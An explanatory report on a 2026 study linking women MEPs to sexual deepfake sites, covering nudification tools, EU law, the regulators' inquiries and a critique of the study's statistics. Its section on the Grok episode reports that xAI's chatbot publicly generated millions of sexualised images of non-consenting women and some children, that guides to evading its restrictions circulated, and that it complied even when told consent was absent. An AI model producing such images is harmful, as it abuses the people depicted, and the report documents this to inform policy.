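# Sexual deepfakes of women in the European Parliament: the October 2026 study and the debate over how governments should respond

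## Sexual deepfakes and how they reached the European Parliament's agenda

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. In October 2026, researchers at Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin think tank, linked 46 women in the European Parliament, about one in six, to such material or to websites that offer to make it. Their list also included four men. The Parliament, which has 720 members (MEPs), had spent part of that year negotiating an EU-wide ban on the tools that produce these images. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

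Researchers and lawyers also use a wider term, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), for any intimate image, real or fake, that someone makes or shares without the consent of the person shown. This includes a private photograph that a former partner passes around. Sexual deepfakes are NCII made with AI. Unlike leaked photographs, they don't require an intimate picture to exist beforehand.

A nudification tool, or nudifier, is an app, website or model that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Benjamin Shultz, the lead author of the October study, describes how these tools can produce a fabricated sexual image from a headshot, a holiday photo or a campaign portrait within seconds. One picture of a face is enough because the model has learned what human bodies look like from many other images. The model invents the body, so the result reveals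 nothing about the victim's actual body. Shultz points out that many of the apps do not work on photographs of men. This is because their training data contain more images of women. Private individuals might try to take their photographs offline, but MEPs can't, because their official portraits are on the Parliament's own website.

Some nudification tools run on a company's servers, where the company could refuse a request or shut the service down. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) and run or modify the model on their own computer. The developer cannot control how those copies are used or take them back.

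How much of this is aimed at women is known only roughly. Shultz cites a much-repeated estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online are pornographic and that 99% of those show women. Trindade Pereira's Euronews article, *How is cyberviolence against women and girls spreading across Europe?*, attributes a similar figure to a 2023 report by Security Hero. The estimate covers only videos, so it is a poor guide to the still images that nudifiers produce.

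### Who makes EU law and who enforces it

The Parliament cannot pass a law alone or enforce one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend the proposal and must agree on the final text.

The ban on nudification tools became law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed the package late in 2025 to simplify rules for business. Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, which the Commission welcomed in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). By then the package included the ban. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who steered the bill through committee, was "proud that this Parliament fought for the ban", according to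 the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, with a grace period before the ban applied.

The Commission and national authorities enforce the law, not the Parliament. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that its AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act together on 2 August 2026. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms and search engines, the Commission supervises the largest services and national regulators handle most of the others. Police and prosecutors belong to the member states, whose criminal laws differ; Shultz counts 27 sets of rules on deepfake pornography. An MEP who finds her own face on such a site therefore has to complain like anyone else, and MEPs who want the law enforced have to press the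 Commission and the national governments.

### The Grok episode

By January 2026 sexual deepfakes had spread from obscure websites to the social network X. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which at the time also owned X, has a public account there, and users can ask it to alter photographs. From late December they asked it in enormous numbers to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses, and Grok's account posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many.

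On 3 January, Fatimah (2026) reported for DW, in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, that the chatbot's account had posted an early acknowledgement of "lapses in safeguards" and said fixes were under way. The post was a weak substitute for a company statement, and X and xAI did not answer the Times reporters' requests for comment.

Estimates of how many of the images were sexual depend on who counted and what they counted. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that researches online hate and disinformation, estimated the total from a random sample. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over earlier research on X; a court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January. AI Forensics, a European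 nonprofit that investigates influential algorithms, examined both images and requests. In March, the EPP Group, the largest political group in the Parliament, gave its own figure in *Letting AI strip women is a new form of gender-based violence* (2026).

| Who | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
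| CCDH | Random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests | People in minimal attire | 53%, of which 81% appeared to be women |
| EPP Group | No count of its own | Sexualised images of women | "Nearly one in two" of 4.4 million |

The 41% and 65% estimates differ mostly because the Times team and CCDH counted different things. CCDH, which reported the higher figure, included men and children, and it classed an image as sexualised if it showed a sexual position, revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or fluid meant to look sexual. The Times team counted only women and called its estimate conservative. Multiplying the two AI Forensics percentages gives about 43% of images showing women in minimal attire, close to the Times figure.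 The EPP Group's total matches the Times count, so its "nearly one in two" appears to be the same 41%, rounded up.

The figure for children is based on far fewer images. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000. With a count that small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate, and its category is not limited to criminal images and includes swimwear. Many of the images may well have been criminal, but CCDH's method could not establish how many.

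CCDH also did not count sexual deepfakes in the strict sense. It did not examine the original photographs or the prompts and did not determine consent, according to *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Its definition of a sexualised image includes pictures without nudity, such as Musk's bikini picture, though that distinction may matter little to a woman whom a stranger has stripped to a bikini against her will. Even so, the scale was new. Conger and colleagues compare it with one of the largest deepfake forums, since closed, which hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. Images are quicker to make than videos, but if only one in forty of the 1.8 million images met the strict definition, Grok's account still published more sexual deepfakes in nine days than that forum held.

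### What X changed, and what the regulators have done

On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the volume dropped. The following week X announced that users could no longer prompt the account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikini images but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions also did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

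The problem continued after the announcement. In June, Wired journalists found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician on Grok's website, according to *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), published by the French technology site Clubic. Guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock-market listing filing. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok still generated sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, though the article doesn't date the tests.

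Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block access to Grok, and authorities in Britain, India and the United States opened inquiries. The two investigations that matter most for Europe are still open.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. On 3 February it concluded that xAI, the company that makes the chatbot, lay outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Ofcom researchers planned a behavioural audit of X for February and March, using accounts and devices the regulator controlled. On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse. It set aside, without a finding, its assessment of X's duties to protect children from harmful but legal material such as pornography. If the evidence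 supports a breach, the next step is a provisional notice, to which X may reply. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January, which it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The legal basis is Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA, which *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) summarises as duties to assess and mitigate a service's systemic risks. The Commission therefore has to show that X failed to examine or reduce the risks of building Grok into its platform, not that any particular image was illegal. The Law Society of Ireland's *X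 faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying at the outset that those risks "seem to have materialised".

The Commission can draw on X's three annual risk reports under the DSA. Vergnolle, who studied them, found that none mentioned Grok as a potential risk and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok belongs in the assessment even if X were to claim that a chatbot is a separate service, because Grok is either part of X or a system related to it. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began investigating.

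### The researchers at Agora

Grok was an unusually convenient target for regulators because it involved one large platform with a known owner. The case also gave a first hint of how often politicians are depicted. AI Forensics found that 6% of the images in its sample showed public figures and that about a third of those were political figures, or roughly 2% of the sample (some 400 pictures). That share includes politicians in ordinary clothes, and it does not cover the many smaller sites that host or advertise sexual deepfakes, which Agora's researchers examined.

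Agora Digitale Transformation is a nonprofit that works on digital change and democracy. It is funded by Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, according to Rochel (2026), *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes*, in the German digital-rights outlet netzpolitik.org. Shultz holds a data fellowship at Agora. He is also lead researcher at The American Sunlight Project, a Washington organisation that exposes online harms, and is writing a doctoral dissertation on how deepfake sexual abuse affects democracy at Hochschule Neu-Ulm, a German university of applied sciences. His method began with an American Sunlight Project study of how often members of the US Congress appear on sites that host deepfakes. Shultz then ran a preliminary search for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies.

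He has taken a position on policy. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, he calls for app stores, web hosts and advertising networks to stop distributing and profiting from nudifiers. The MEP study, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), is a policy brief that makes similar recommendations. This advocacy is a reason to read the counts separately from the recommendations, but not to distrust them, since the brief explains how the team searched and how it sorted the results.

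### The order of events in autumn 2026

The letter from MEPs came before the study of MEPs, and answered a different one.

- **September:** Agora published an audit of the EU's national parliaments, which linked 147 of 5,872 legislators to sexual deepfakes.
- **26 to 30 September:** Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 MEPs.
- **30 September:** In response to the audit of national parliaments, 119 MEPs called in an open letter for tougher action from the Commission and the member states.
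- **5 October:** Agora presented the MEP study at the Parliament in Strasbourg.
- **29 October:** The Parliament's own research staff took up the wider subject. A briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described sexualised attacks on women in visible political roles as a means of deterring them from taking part.
- **2 December:** The ban on nudification tools began to apply.

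## How the study searched for MEPs and what it found

For the MEP study, Shultz and colleagues ran the names of all 720 sitting MEPs through search engines restricted to 200 chosen websites from 26 to 30 September 2026, then sorted the results. They counted an MEP as exposed if her name returned at least one relevant result on those sites, whether or not a fake image of her was online.

### The search, step by step

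The search started with a list of 200 domains (website addresses, such as europa.eu). The list contained sites known to host deepfake pornography, as well as sites for "celebrity leaks" and sites that collect candid photographs of women in public life, including pictures taken up their skirts. Shultz had used 160 domains for the September audit of national parliaments and expanded the list for the MEPs.

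Shultz and colleagues searched these sites with Google Custom Search, a service that lets anyone build a search engine covering only the websites they pick. They built ten engines and assigned 20 domains to each. A program sent the names to Google and collected the results through Google's application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange data. Searching for 720 names with ten engines requires at least 7,200 queries, which cover 144,000 pairings of a name with a domain.

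The team searched with Google, so they could find only pages that Google had visited and added to its index, the store of records from which it draws its results. Google may go on listing an address for months after the page has gone, and much of what the team found was listings for pages that no longer existed.

A custom engine also brings up links that an ordinary user might never see. A normal Google search for an MEP's name usually returns news stories, her official page and her social media accounts, with any link to an obscure nudifier site far below them. An engine that covers only 20 such sites would put the same link at the top. A hit therefore means that Google holds a record connecting the MEP's name with one of the sites, but this method cannot measure how many people come across that record.

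The researchers then assigned each valid hit to one of five categories. They did not contact anyone who makes or distributes the images, and they did not download or store any, which spared the women another set of copies on a think tank's servers. They also did not name any of the affected MEPs, as the Portuguese public broadcaster RTP noted in *"Sensação horrível". Cerca de 50 eurodeputados aparecem em pornografia "deepfake"* (2026). Keeping no copies and withholding the names protects the victims, but it also makes the classification hard for an outsider to check. Someone who doubted a particular case would have to repeat the search, and by then the results might have changed.

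Shultz and colleagues list five categories but number them 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. Shultz's September audit, which used six categories, explains the gap. Its categories 2 and 3 both covered pages that linked to a nudification tool, but only one was for pages that also supplied photographs to feed into it. The October team evidently merged these two and kept the old numbering, so no category of results is missing from the table.

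### What the categories mean

| Category | Code in the brief | What the researchers found | MEPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live depiction | C | A manipulated sexual image of the MEP was online | 8 |
| Gateway site | G | A page with the MEP's biography or portrait linked to a nudification tool | 22 |
| Name-specific result, content available | S | A working page under the MEP's name, photographs to manipulate, or a forum request | 11 |
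| Name-specific result, content not found | S- | Google listed a result, but nobody could find the content any more | 37 |
| Removed domain | R | Google still listed a page from a domain known to be gone, for example after a seizure | 26 |

All eight MEPs in the live depictions were women. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP, has spoken publicly about such images. She learned in September that fake nudes of her were online and, when she opened the links, recognised photographs from one of her first press conferences, according to Skai.gr's *Σεξουαλικά deepfakes* (2026), which drew on her interview with The Guardian. The study does not name the MEPs, so it is not known whether she is one of the eight, but her account describes what this category is meant to capture. Shultz and colleagues define the category as "manipulated imagery", which does not strictly require AI, and in the September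 audit Shultz had included a few pictures that may have come from ordinary photo-editing software.

The pages in the second row, which the study calls gateway sites, need not contain any fake images. In an example reproduced in the brief, an elected official's portrait appears beside a link to a nudification tool. A visitor who follows the link can make a fake image and keep it, and a search of public websites would not find it. Someone has therefore prepared the means to abuse the 22 MEPs in this row, but the number of images actually made is unknown. The page adds little that a determined person could not find, since the Parliament publishes the same portraits, but whoever built it picked out a named woman and reduced the work of making a fake nude image of her to a few clicks. That seems reason enough to count her as exposed to this abuse, but not as depicted in a fake image.

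Shultz and colleagues describe the 11 MEPs in the third row as cases of "expressed demand". For each, someone had set up a page under her name, gathered photographs of her that others could manipulate, or asked in a forum for a fake. A request is good evidence that someone wanted a sexual deepfake of the MEP, but weaker evidence that one exists, since it may have gone unanswered.

The largest category, with 37 MEPs, also has the weakest evidence. Google returned a result that looked specific to each of these MEPs, but Shultz and colleagues could not find the content behind it. They write that the content "may have been removed, deleted, or never existed". They give the example of a site that misuses an official's name for search optimisation. To attract visitors, such a site puts commonly searched names on its pages, and it may have no picture of the person.

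A record from a removed domain is better evidence, because the researchers could be confident about what kind of content had been there and why it was gone. In late September, ten MEPs still had results from one large host of sexual deepfakes that authorities had seized in June 2026. Ten also had results from domains that New York prosecutors had seized more recently. Even if these were 20 different MEPs, at least six of the 26 in this row must have been listed on other domains that had since disappeared.

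It is debatable whether such leftovers belong in a count of people affected by sexual deepfakes. A dead link doesn't show a sexual image, but the listing can still connect an MEP's name with pornography for anyone who sees it. For the removed domains, it is also a trace of something that used to be online. The leftovers are much more useful for measuring how slowly search results catch up with a seizure than for estimating how many MEPs had a fake image online in September.

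### Why the rows cannot be added up

The five rows sum to 104 because many of the 50 exposed MEPs appear in more than one row, with an average of about two rows each. An MEP might have a gateway page on one site, a dead link on another and a leftover listing from a seized domain. The table does not show which combinations occurred, so the number of MEPs in any group of rows can only be given as a range.

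Between 22 and 41 MEPs had results that a visitor could still have opened. Eight had live depictions, 22 were on gateway sites and 11 had name-specific results with available content. The total is 22 if the gateway group includes everyone in the other two groups, and 41 if no MEP is in more than one group. The remaining 9 to 28 MEPs were counted only because of leftover search records.

Shultz and colleagues report in the brief that 46 MEPs had at least one leftover record, either from a removed domain or with content that could not be found. Since 26 MEPs had a record from a removed domain and 37 had one with missing content, 17 must have had both (26 + 37 − 46 = 17). The other 20 MEPs with missing content had no record from a removed domain.

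The study counted at most those 20 MEPs solely on results whose content may never have existed. Some of them probably also had a gateway page or a live depiction, which would make the number smaller. Excluding every result with missing content would therefore still leave at least 30 of the 50 MEPs.

The findings include 46 exposed women and 46 MEPs with leftover search records, but these are probably not the same 46 people. The groups would be identical only if the four MEPs without leftover records were the four men. That is improbable because eight of the nine men in the September audit appeared only in results whose content could not be found. If the male MEPs resemble those men, most of them have leftover records and a few of the women do not.

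### How much of "one in six" survives a stricter count

The percentages for women use an estimate of the number of women in the Parliament, not an official count. If the 46 exposed women are about one in six women members, the 720 members include about 276 women and 444 men. Any number of women from 253 to 299 would round to one in six, so the largest percentages below could be off by a point or two, and the smallest by much less.

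| What counts as being affected | Women MEPs | Share of about 276 |
|---|---|---|
| Any coded result, the study's own measure | 46 | 17% |
| Any result except one with missing content | 26 to 46 | 9% to 17% |
| Something a visitor could still open | 18 to 41 | 7% to 15% |
| A live depiction | 8 | 3% |

The lower end of each range assumes that all four exposed men belong to the group in question, which gives the smallest possible number of women. For example, at least 30 MEPs had a result whose content was not missing, so at least 26 of them were women.

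The "one in six" figure is correct for women whose names Google connects with these sites, but it is nearly six times too high for women who had a fake sexual image online at the time of the search. The study supports a figure of about one in 35 for the latter. This lower figure leaves out any woman who appears only on a gateway site, though she has a legitimate complaint even if no fake picture of her exists.

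Four of about 444 male MEPs, or 0.9%, were exposed. Women were therefore about 18 times as likely as men to be exposed, but that ratio is imprecise because so few men were. It would fall to about 15 with five exposed men and rise to about 25 with three. Women were still clearly more likely to be exposed. If being a woman had made no difference, about 19 of the 50 exposed MEPs would have been women, but the researchers found 46.

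Shultz and colleagues write that the problem affects "all major party groups from across the political spectrum", and they list seven: the Greens/EFA, the EPP, The Left, Renew, the S&D, the ESN and the Patriots. "All" is slightly too strong, because the Parliament has eight groups and the missing one, the European Conservatives and Reformists, is larger than several on the list. Still, the seven run from the far left to the far right, which suggests that the makers of these pages are not just pursuing one party's opponents. The list has no numbers for each group, so it cannot show whether some attract more abuse than others. The brief also says that exposure increases with an MEP's visibility, which is similar to what Shultz had found in a regression on national legislators.

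### What the search could miss and what it could wrongly include

The most obvious gap is private material. Google can't index a sexual deepfake of an MEP that someone sends to a closed chat group, or one that someone makes at home with an open-weight model and keeps. These may be the most common uses of nudification tools, and no audit of public websites can count them.

The search can also miss public images. The 200 domains were specialist sites, so the search was not designed to find pictures on general platforms, such as those that Grok's account had posted on X in January. New or obscure sites may have been missing from the list. Because the team searched for names, it would also have missed an image posted without a name, under a nickname or with a misspelling. Spelling is particularly difficult because the parliament's members come from 27 countries, and some write their names in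 Greek or Cyrillic letters at home.

The count could also miss MEPs who had fought back with some success. If an MEP persuaded Google to remove a page with a fake image of her from its search results (de-index it), a search through Google would no longer find the page. She could then drop out of the count even if the image stayed online for anyone with the address.

The search also covered only five days. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) points out that once someone has posted a fake image, others can copy and re-share it faster than anyone can track it down. The eight live depictions are those that could be found in the last days of September, and the number may have been different a month earlier or later.

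Errors in the other direction come mainly from names. An MEP may share hers with a performer in real pornography. When Shultz tested the method on 100 invented names for the September audit, seven matched real adult performers, so the coders had to watch for such coincidences among the MEPs. A result that no longer opens is harder to check, because no picture or biography is left to show whom the page was about. Pages that use politicians' names to attract searches add to the problem, and they too would tend to end up in the category with missing content.

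The search of the listed domains may also have found material that is not a deepfake. A site for leaked or candid photographs can show a real picture of an MEP, taken or published without her consent. That is still abuse, and it may be non-consensual intimate imagery, but readers who see "deepfake pornography" in the headline will assume that AI made it.

Shultz and colleagues found gateway pages for 22 MEPs, at least 18 of them women. Software may well have built the pages, but the names on them were not a random draw from the Parliament. A site that had simply copied the Parliament's list of members would have a page for each of the 720, most of them men.

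These errors do not cancel out, because they affect different numbers. Wrongly included results would mostly inflate the category with missing content, and therefore the total of 50. Missed results matter most for the count of women MEPs of whom someone has made a sexual deepfake. That count, eight, is probably too low, and perhaps far too low. The total of 50 could be too high or too low.

### From "associated with" to "appeared in"

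Shultz and colleagues found that 50 MEPs were "depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography". Most were counted as "associated with" it, since only eight were depicted in images that were still online. The heading above the results is less careful. It describes 50 MEPs as "affected by deepfake pornography", which could easily be misread as meaning that fake images of all 50 were in circulation.

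Several news reports went further, claiming that at least 46 women and four men had "appeared in" fake pornographic images created by AI. The Spanish news agency EFE reported this on the afternoon of 5 October, and the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color carried the story as *Una de cada seis eurodiputadas, afectadas por contenido pornográfico 'deepfake' en línea* (2026). A little over an hour later, Executive Digest made the same claim in Portuguese in *Cerca de 50 eurodeputados aparecem em pornografia 'deepfake'* (2026), based on copy from the Portuguese agency Lusa, and RTP followed in the evening. The three reports' opening sentences are so alike that they probably have a common origin, so they should not count as three independent readings of the study.

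The claim that all 50 "appeared in" images goes beyond the evidence. The eight women with live depictions certainly did, and some of the MEPs with records from removed domains probably did too, but there is no support for the claim about an MEP whose only result was a gateway page or a dead link. "At least" is also doubtful, because some of the dead links may be false alarms and the true number could be below 50. Further down in the same article, RTP itself explained that the 50 cases included links to nudification tools and indexed content from pages that courts had taken offline.

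Tech Times UK's *EU Women Politicians Targeted by Sick AI 'Nudifier' Apps* (2026) explains clearly that exposure does not necessarily mean that an explicit deepfake was online. Yet its summary links all 46 women to "AI nudifier platforms", although the study found gateway pages for only 22 MEPs. The headline of *KI-Nacktbilder* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper Heute, avoided the question of images by calling every sixth woman MEP "affected", much as the researchers' own heading did. Skai.gr wrote that such content had "targeted" the 50 MEPs. That word suits a forum request or a gateway page, but is a poor fit for a listing whose content may never have existed.

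Other reports mixed up the two Agora studies. The Spanish site Radiocable's *La pornografía 'deepfake' contra las mujeres políticas se extiende por Europa* (2026) kept the researchers' cautious wording but attributed the figures for MEPs and for national legislators to "the same study". Martínez Collado's (2026) article of the same title, in the Spanish newspaper Público, led with the finding that women were 33 times more likely to be victims than their male colleagues. The page's title is about MEPs, but that figure comes from the September audit of national parliaments. The confusion is understandable, because Shultz and colleagues repeat the figure in the MEP study, though they attribute it to the earlier audit.

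The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, gave a different total. Opening the plenary session on the day Agora presented its study, she told members that deepfake pornography websites had targeted 60 of them, mainly women, with false and altered images. The Brussels Times reports this figure in *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026), and the Slovenian news site Siol.net gives "approximately 60" in *Več evropskih poslank tarča poronografskih spletnih strani*. Neither outlet gives a source for the number, and no figure in the study matches it. Metsola may have had reports from members whom the researchers' search missed, or she may have rounded up. Without an explanation from the Parliament, the researchers' 50 is the better figure to use because they describe how they arrived at it.

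The Spanish outlet Qué! soon changed her figure of 60 as well. In the headline of *Investigan el acoso con 'deepfakes' a cerca de 60 eurodiputadas* (2026), it referred to about 60 women, although the 60 members included men. It also reported, in its summary of the Agora study, that about 50 women MEPs appeared in fake sexual images, whereas the researchers had found eight in images that were still online.

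## The earlier audit of 5,872 national legislators

From 16 to 20 July 2026, ten weeks before the MEP search, Shultz ran the same kind of search on the names of 5,872 members of the EU's 27 national parliaments. He published the results in September. The audit covered eight times as many people as the MEP study, enough to check whether something other than sex explains the gap between women and men, and to compare countries with and without laws against sexual deepfakes.

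Shultz found 138 women and nine men who were exposed, from 22 countries. The EU's lower houses and single-chamber parliaments have about 6,218 members, so the audit covered 94.4% of them. He left out vacant seats. He also left out non-binary members, independents and members outside any party group, because there were too few of them for statistical analysis. Only 36 of the 160 domains he searched produced hits.

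Rochel reports that in 38 of the 147 cases, the search led directly to fake sexual images or videos. Shultz also counted as live one legislator's likeness that came with a downloadable AI model, on a platform where developers share such models. Eight of the nine men had only search records whose content nobody could find, so Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026) can't be right in placing everyone else on gateway sites. The article adds that several of these sites rated the women's bodies. Suzanne Kröger, a Dutch politician among the women identified, called the findings "really deeply disturbing" and pointed out that millions of women outside politics face the same abuse.

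### The check with 100 invented names

A search like this could wrongly find results for everybody, because some websites create a page for any name a visitor types in, and a search engine may return loose matches when it has no good ones. To test for this, Shultz generated 100 made-up names and ran them through the same procedure. Seven matched real adult performers, and the other 93 produced nothing.

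This rules out the crudest error, in which the sites or the search engine return hits for any name. Shultz concludes that the hits on legislators reflect "targeted rather than indiscriminate activity", but the test does not establish that. A site that automatically built pages for everyone on a list of well-known people would include real politicians but not invented ones, even if nobody had singled anyone out.

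The seven collisions show how much the audit depends on the human coders' judgement. If real legislators' names matched performers' names at the same rate, there would be about 410 false matches among 5,872 people, nearly three times the number of legislators Shultz counted as exposed. Legislators' names may be less common than those from a name generator, so the real number could be much lower, but the coders must still have had some false matches to throw out.

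A sample of 100 is also small. Even with no false alarms among 93 names, the true rate could be as high as 3%, and 3% of 5,872 is more than the 147 people in the results. The men in the audit are a better control group than the invented names. Of almost 4,000 men, only nine had a hit that remained after coding. If the method produced many false alarms regardless of sex, far more men would have had one. It could still produce false alarms that affect mainly women, such as a match with a female performer's name on a page that no longer opens.

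### From raw rates to "33 times"

Saliou (2026), in *Union européenne : 138 députées victimes de deepfakes pornographiques*, reports exposure rates of 7.3% for women and 0.2% for men. If the 138 women in the title make up that 7.3%, the audit included about 1,890 women and 3,980 men.

| | Exposed | Not exposed | Share exposed | Odds of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 138 | about 1,750 | 7.3%, or 1 in 14 | 0.079 |
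| Men | 9 | about 3,970 | 0.23%, or 1 in 440 | 0.0023 |

Shultz rounds the men's rate to one in 500. The last column needs explanation because his best-known result, that women are 33 times more likely than men to face exposure, is an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of people it happens to divided by the number it doesn't happen to. For women in the audit that is 138 divided by about 1,750, or 0.079, and for men 9 divided by about 3,970, or 0.0023, which gives a raw odds ratio of about 35. When an event is rare, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so reading an odds ratio as "times more likely" is only slightly inaccurate. Here, 33 times the odds is about 31 times the probability.

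The raw ratio could mislead if women in parliament differ from men in other ways that attract abuse. Suppose that women legislators are younger on average, and that the makers of deepfakes prefer young targets of either sex. Part of the apparent effect of sex would then be an effect of age. Shultz used logistic regression to separate such influences. The model has the form

log(odds of exposure) = a + b₁ × woman + b₂ × age + b₃ × senior office + …

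where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. Each b measures how much one factor changes the odds while the others stay the same. An odds ratio of 33 corresponds to a b₁ of about 3.5, because e (about 2.718) to the power of 3.5 is 33. Besides sex, Shultz included age, migration background, senior office, political orientation, and whether the legislator's country had a law specifically on deepfakes. He estimated migration background from names with an online tool and calls this a challenge across so many countries. A measure that rough could easily hide a real effect.

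Ordinary logistic regression estimates are the values that make the observed data most probable, and they tend to be too extreme when the outcome is rare. If the search had found no exposed men, the odds for men would have been zero and the odds ratio infinite, which is implausible. Shultz therefore used a correction devised by the statistician David Firth, which penalises extreme estimates and keeps them finite.

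When a comparison involves only two groups, Firth's correction has the same effect as adding 0.5 to each of the four counts. This changes the numbers of exposed people from 138 and 9 to 138.5 and 9.5, and lowers the raw odds ratio from 35 to 33, the same as Shultz's adjusted figure. The correction alone could therefore account for the difference between the raw and adjusted ratios. Age, office, politics and the other factors explain almost none of the gap between women and men, unless their effects cancel out.

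The figure of 33 is imprecise because only nine men were exposed. The 95% confidence interval for the raw odds ratio runs from about 18 to about 68. Even the low end is a very large difference, and chance can't realistically explain it.

### Ministers and party leaders

Shultz found "substantially higher predicted exposure" for women who were or had been cabinet ministers or party leaders than for other women. He reports a p-value of 0.000, meaning below 0.0005, so a pattern this strong would be very unlikely if holding these positions made no difference. Because women reach them mainly through political success, he argues that success itself exposes women to a harm that it does not bring men.

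The part of this argument about women is plausible. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026) likewise reports more sexualised attacks on women who seek higher office. A minister also has more photographs in circulation and more people searching for her name, which makes her useful to site operators who want visitors. Part of the effect may also be due to time, because Shultz included former office-holders, and such pages about someone who led a party ten years ago have had ten years to accumulate.

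Nine exposed men are too few to show whether high office raises the risk for men too. Male ministers might be several times as exposed as male backbenchers and still face a tiny risk. The audit supports the claim that senior women face a level of risk that hardly any man does, but not that seniority affects risk differently for women and men.

Shultz had also reached a different result a few months earlier, when he found in a preliminary study of eight democracies that seniority predicted little. He searched only about two dozen domains for that study, all of which hosted deepfakes. The 160 domains in the September audit included gateway sites and other pages organised around well-known names, where fame may matter more.

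Fame also matters in a US count of deepfakes. The Tampa Free Press reported that one in five US Cabinet members had featured in a deepfake, compared with 1.6% of the House of Representatives. But the count includes non-sexual deepfakes, so it is weak evidence of the risk to a woman minister in Europe.

### Why countries with deepfake laws did no better

Shultz found no lower exposure in countries with laws specifically on deepfakes. He interprets this as "an enforcement gap rather than a policy failure", meaning that the laws are sound but governments don't put enough effort behind them. According to Tech Times UK, he says countries differ in how they prosecute cases, how quickly material is removed and how much they invest in enforcement. He may be right, but the model included only whether a country had a law, not how the country enforced it. The result is therefore also consistent with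 the laws being ineffective even when enforced.

Some of Shultz's own criticisms are about the design of the laws. In October 2025, Italy made it a crime to spread deepfakes, but the law lets the authorities act only if the victim complains, and it covers the person who spread the image, not the tool that made it. A larger budget would not let Italian prosecutors act without a complaint, and the victim may not know that the image exists.

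Shultz's preliminary study had found the opposite. Legislators in countries with explicit prohibitions were "meaningfully less likely" to appear, which he took as a sign that clear laws can deter. Probably neither study could measure the laws' effect well, since the two were months apart and used similar methods, and the laws are unlikely to have stopped working in between.

One reason is that a law applies to a whole country. The September audit has 5,872 legislators but only 27 countries, and the preliminary study had eight. Legislators in the same country share not only a law but also a language, a media culture and a level of interest from deepfake makers abroad. If Italy has many exposed legislators, that is one observation about Italian law, however many people it involves. Firth's correction deals with rare outcomes but doesn't solve this problem. The number of countries with a law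 may also be very small. In October, Shultz and colleagues gave Australia, France, Italy and the United States as examples, and only France and Italy are in the EU. If no other EU country had such a law, the comparison would be between two countries and 25 others. The finding that five countries had no exposed women also means little, because at the average rate a parliament with 20 women would have none about one time in five.

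The laws were also new. Italy's was nine months old when Shultz ran the search, and France's dates from 2024. A search of this kind counts what has built up online over years, including records of pages that no longer exist. Suppose, for illustration, that pages had accumulated at a steady rate for five years, except that a new law halved the rate for the last nine months. The total would be only 7.5% lower than without the law, a difference far too small to detect among 147 people. Deterrence would show up first in the number of new images, which the audit did not measure.

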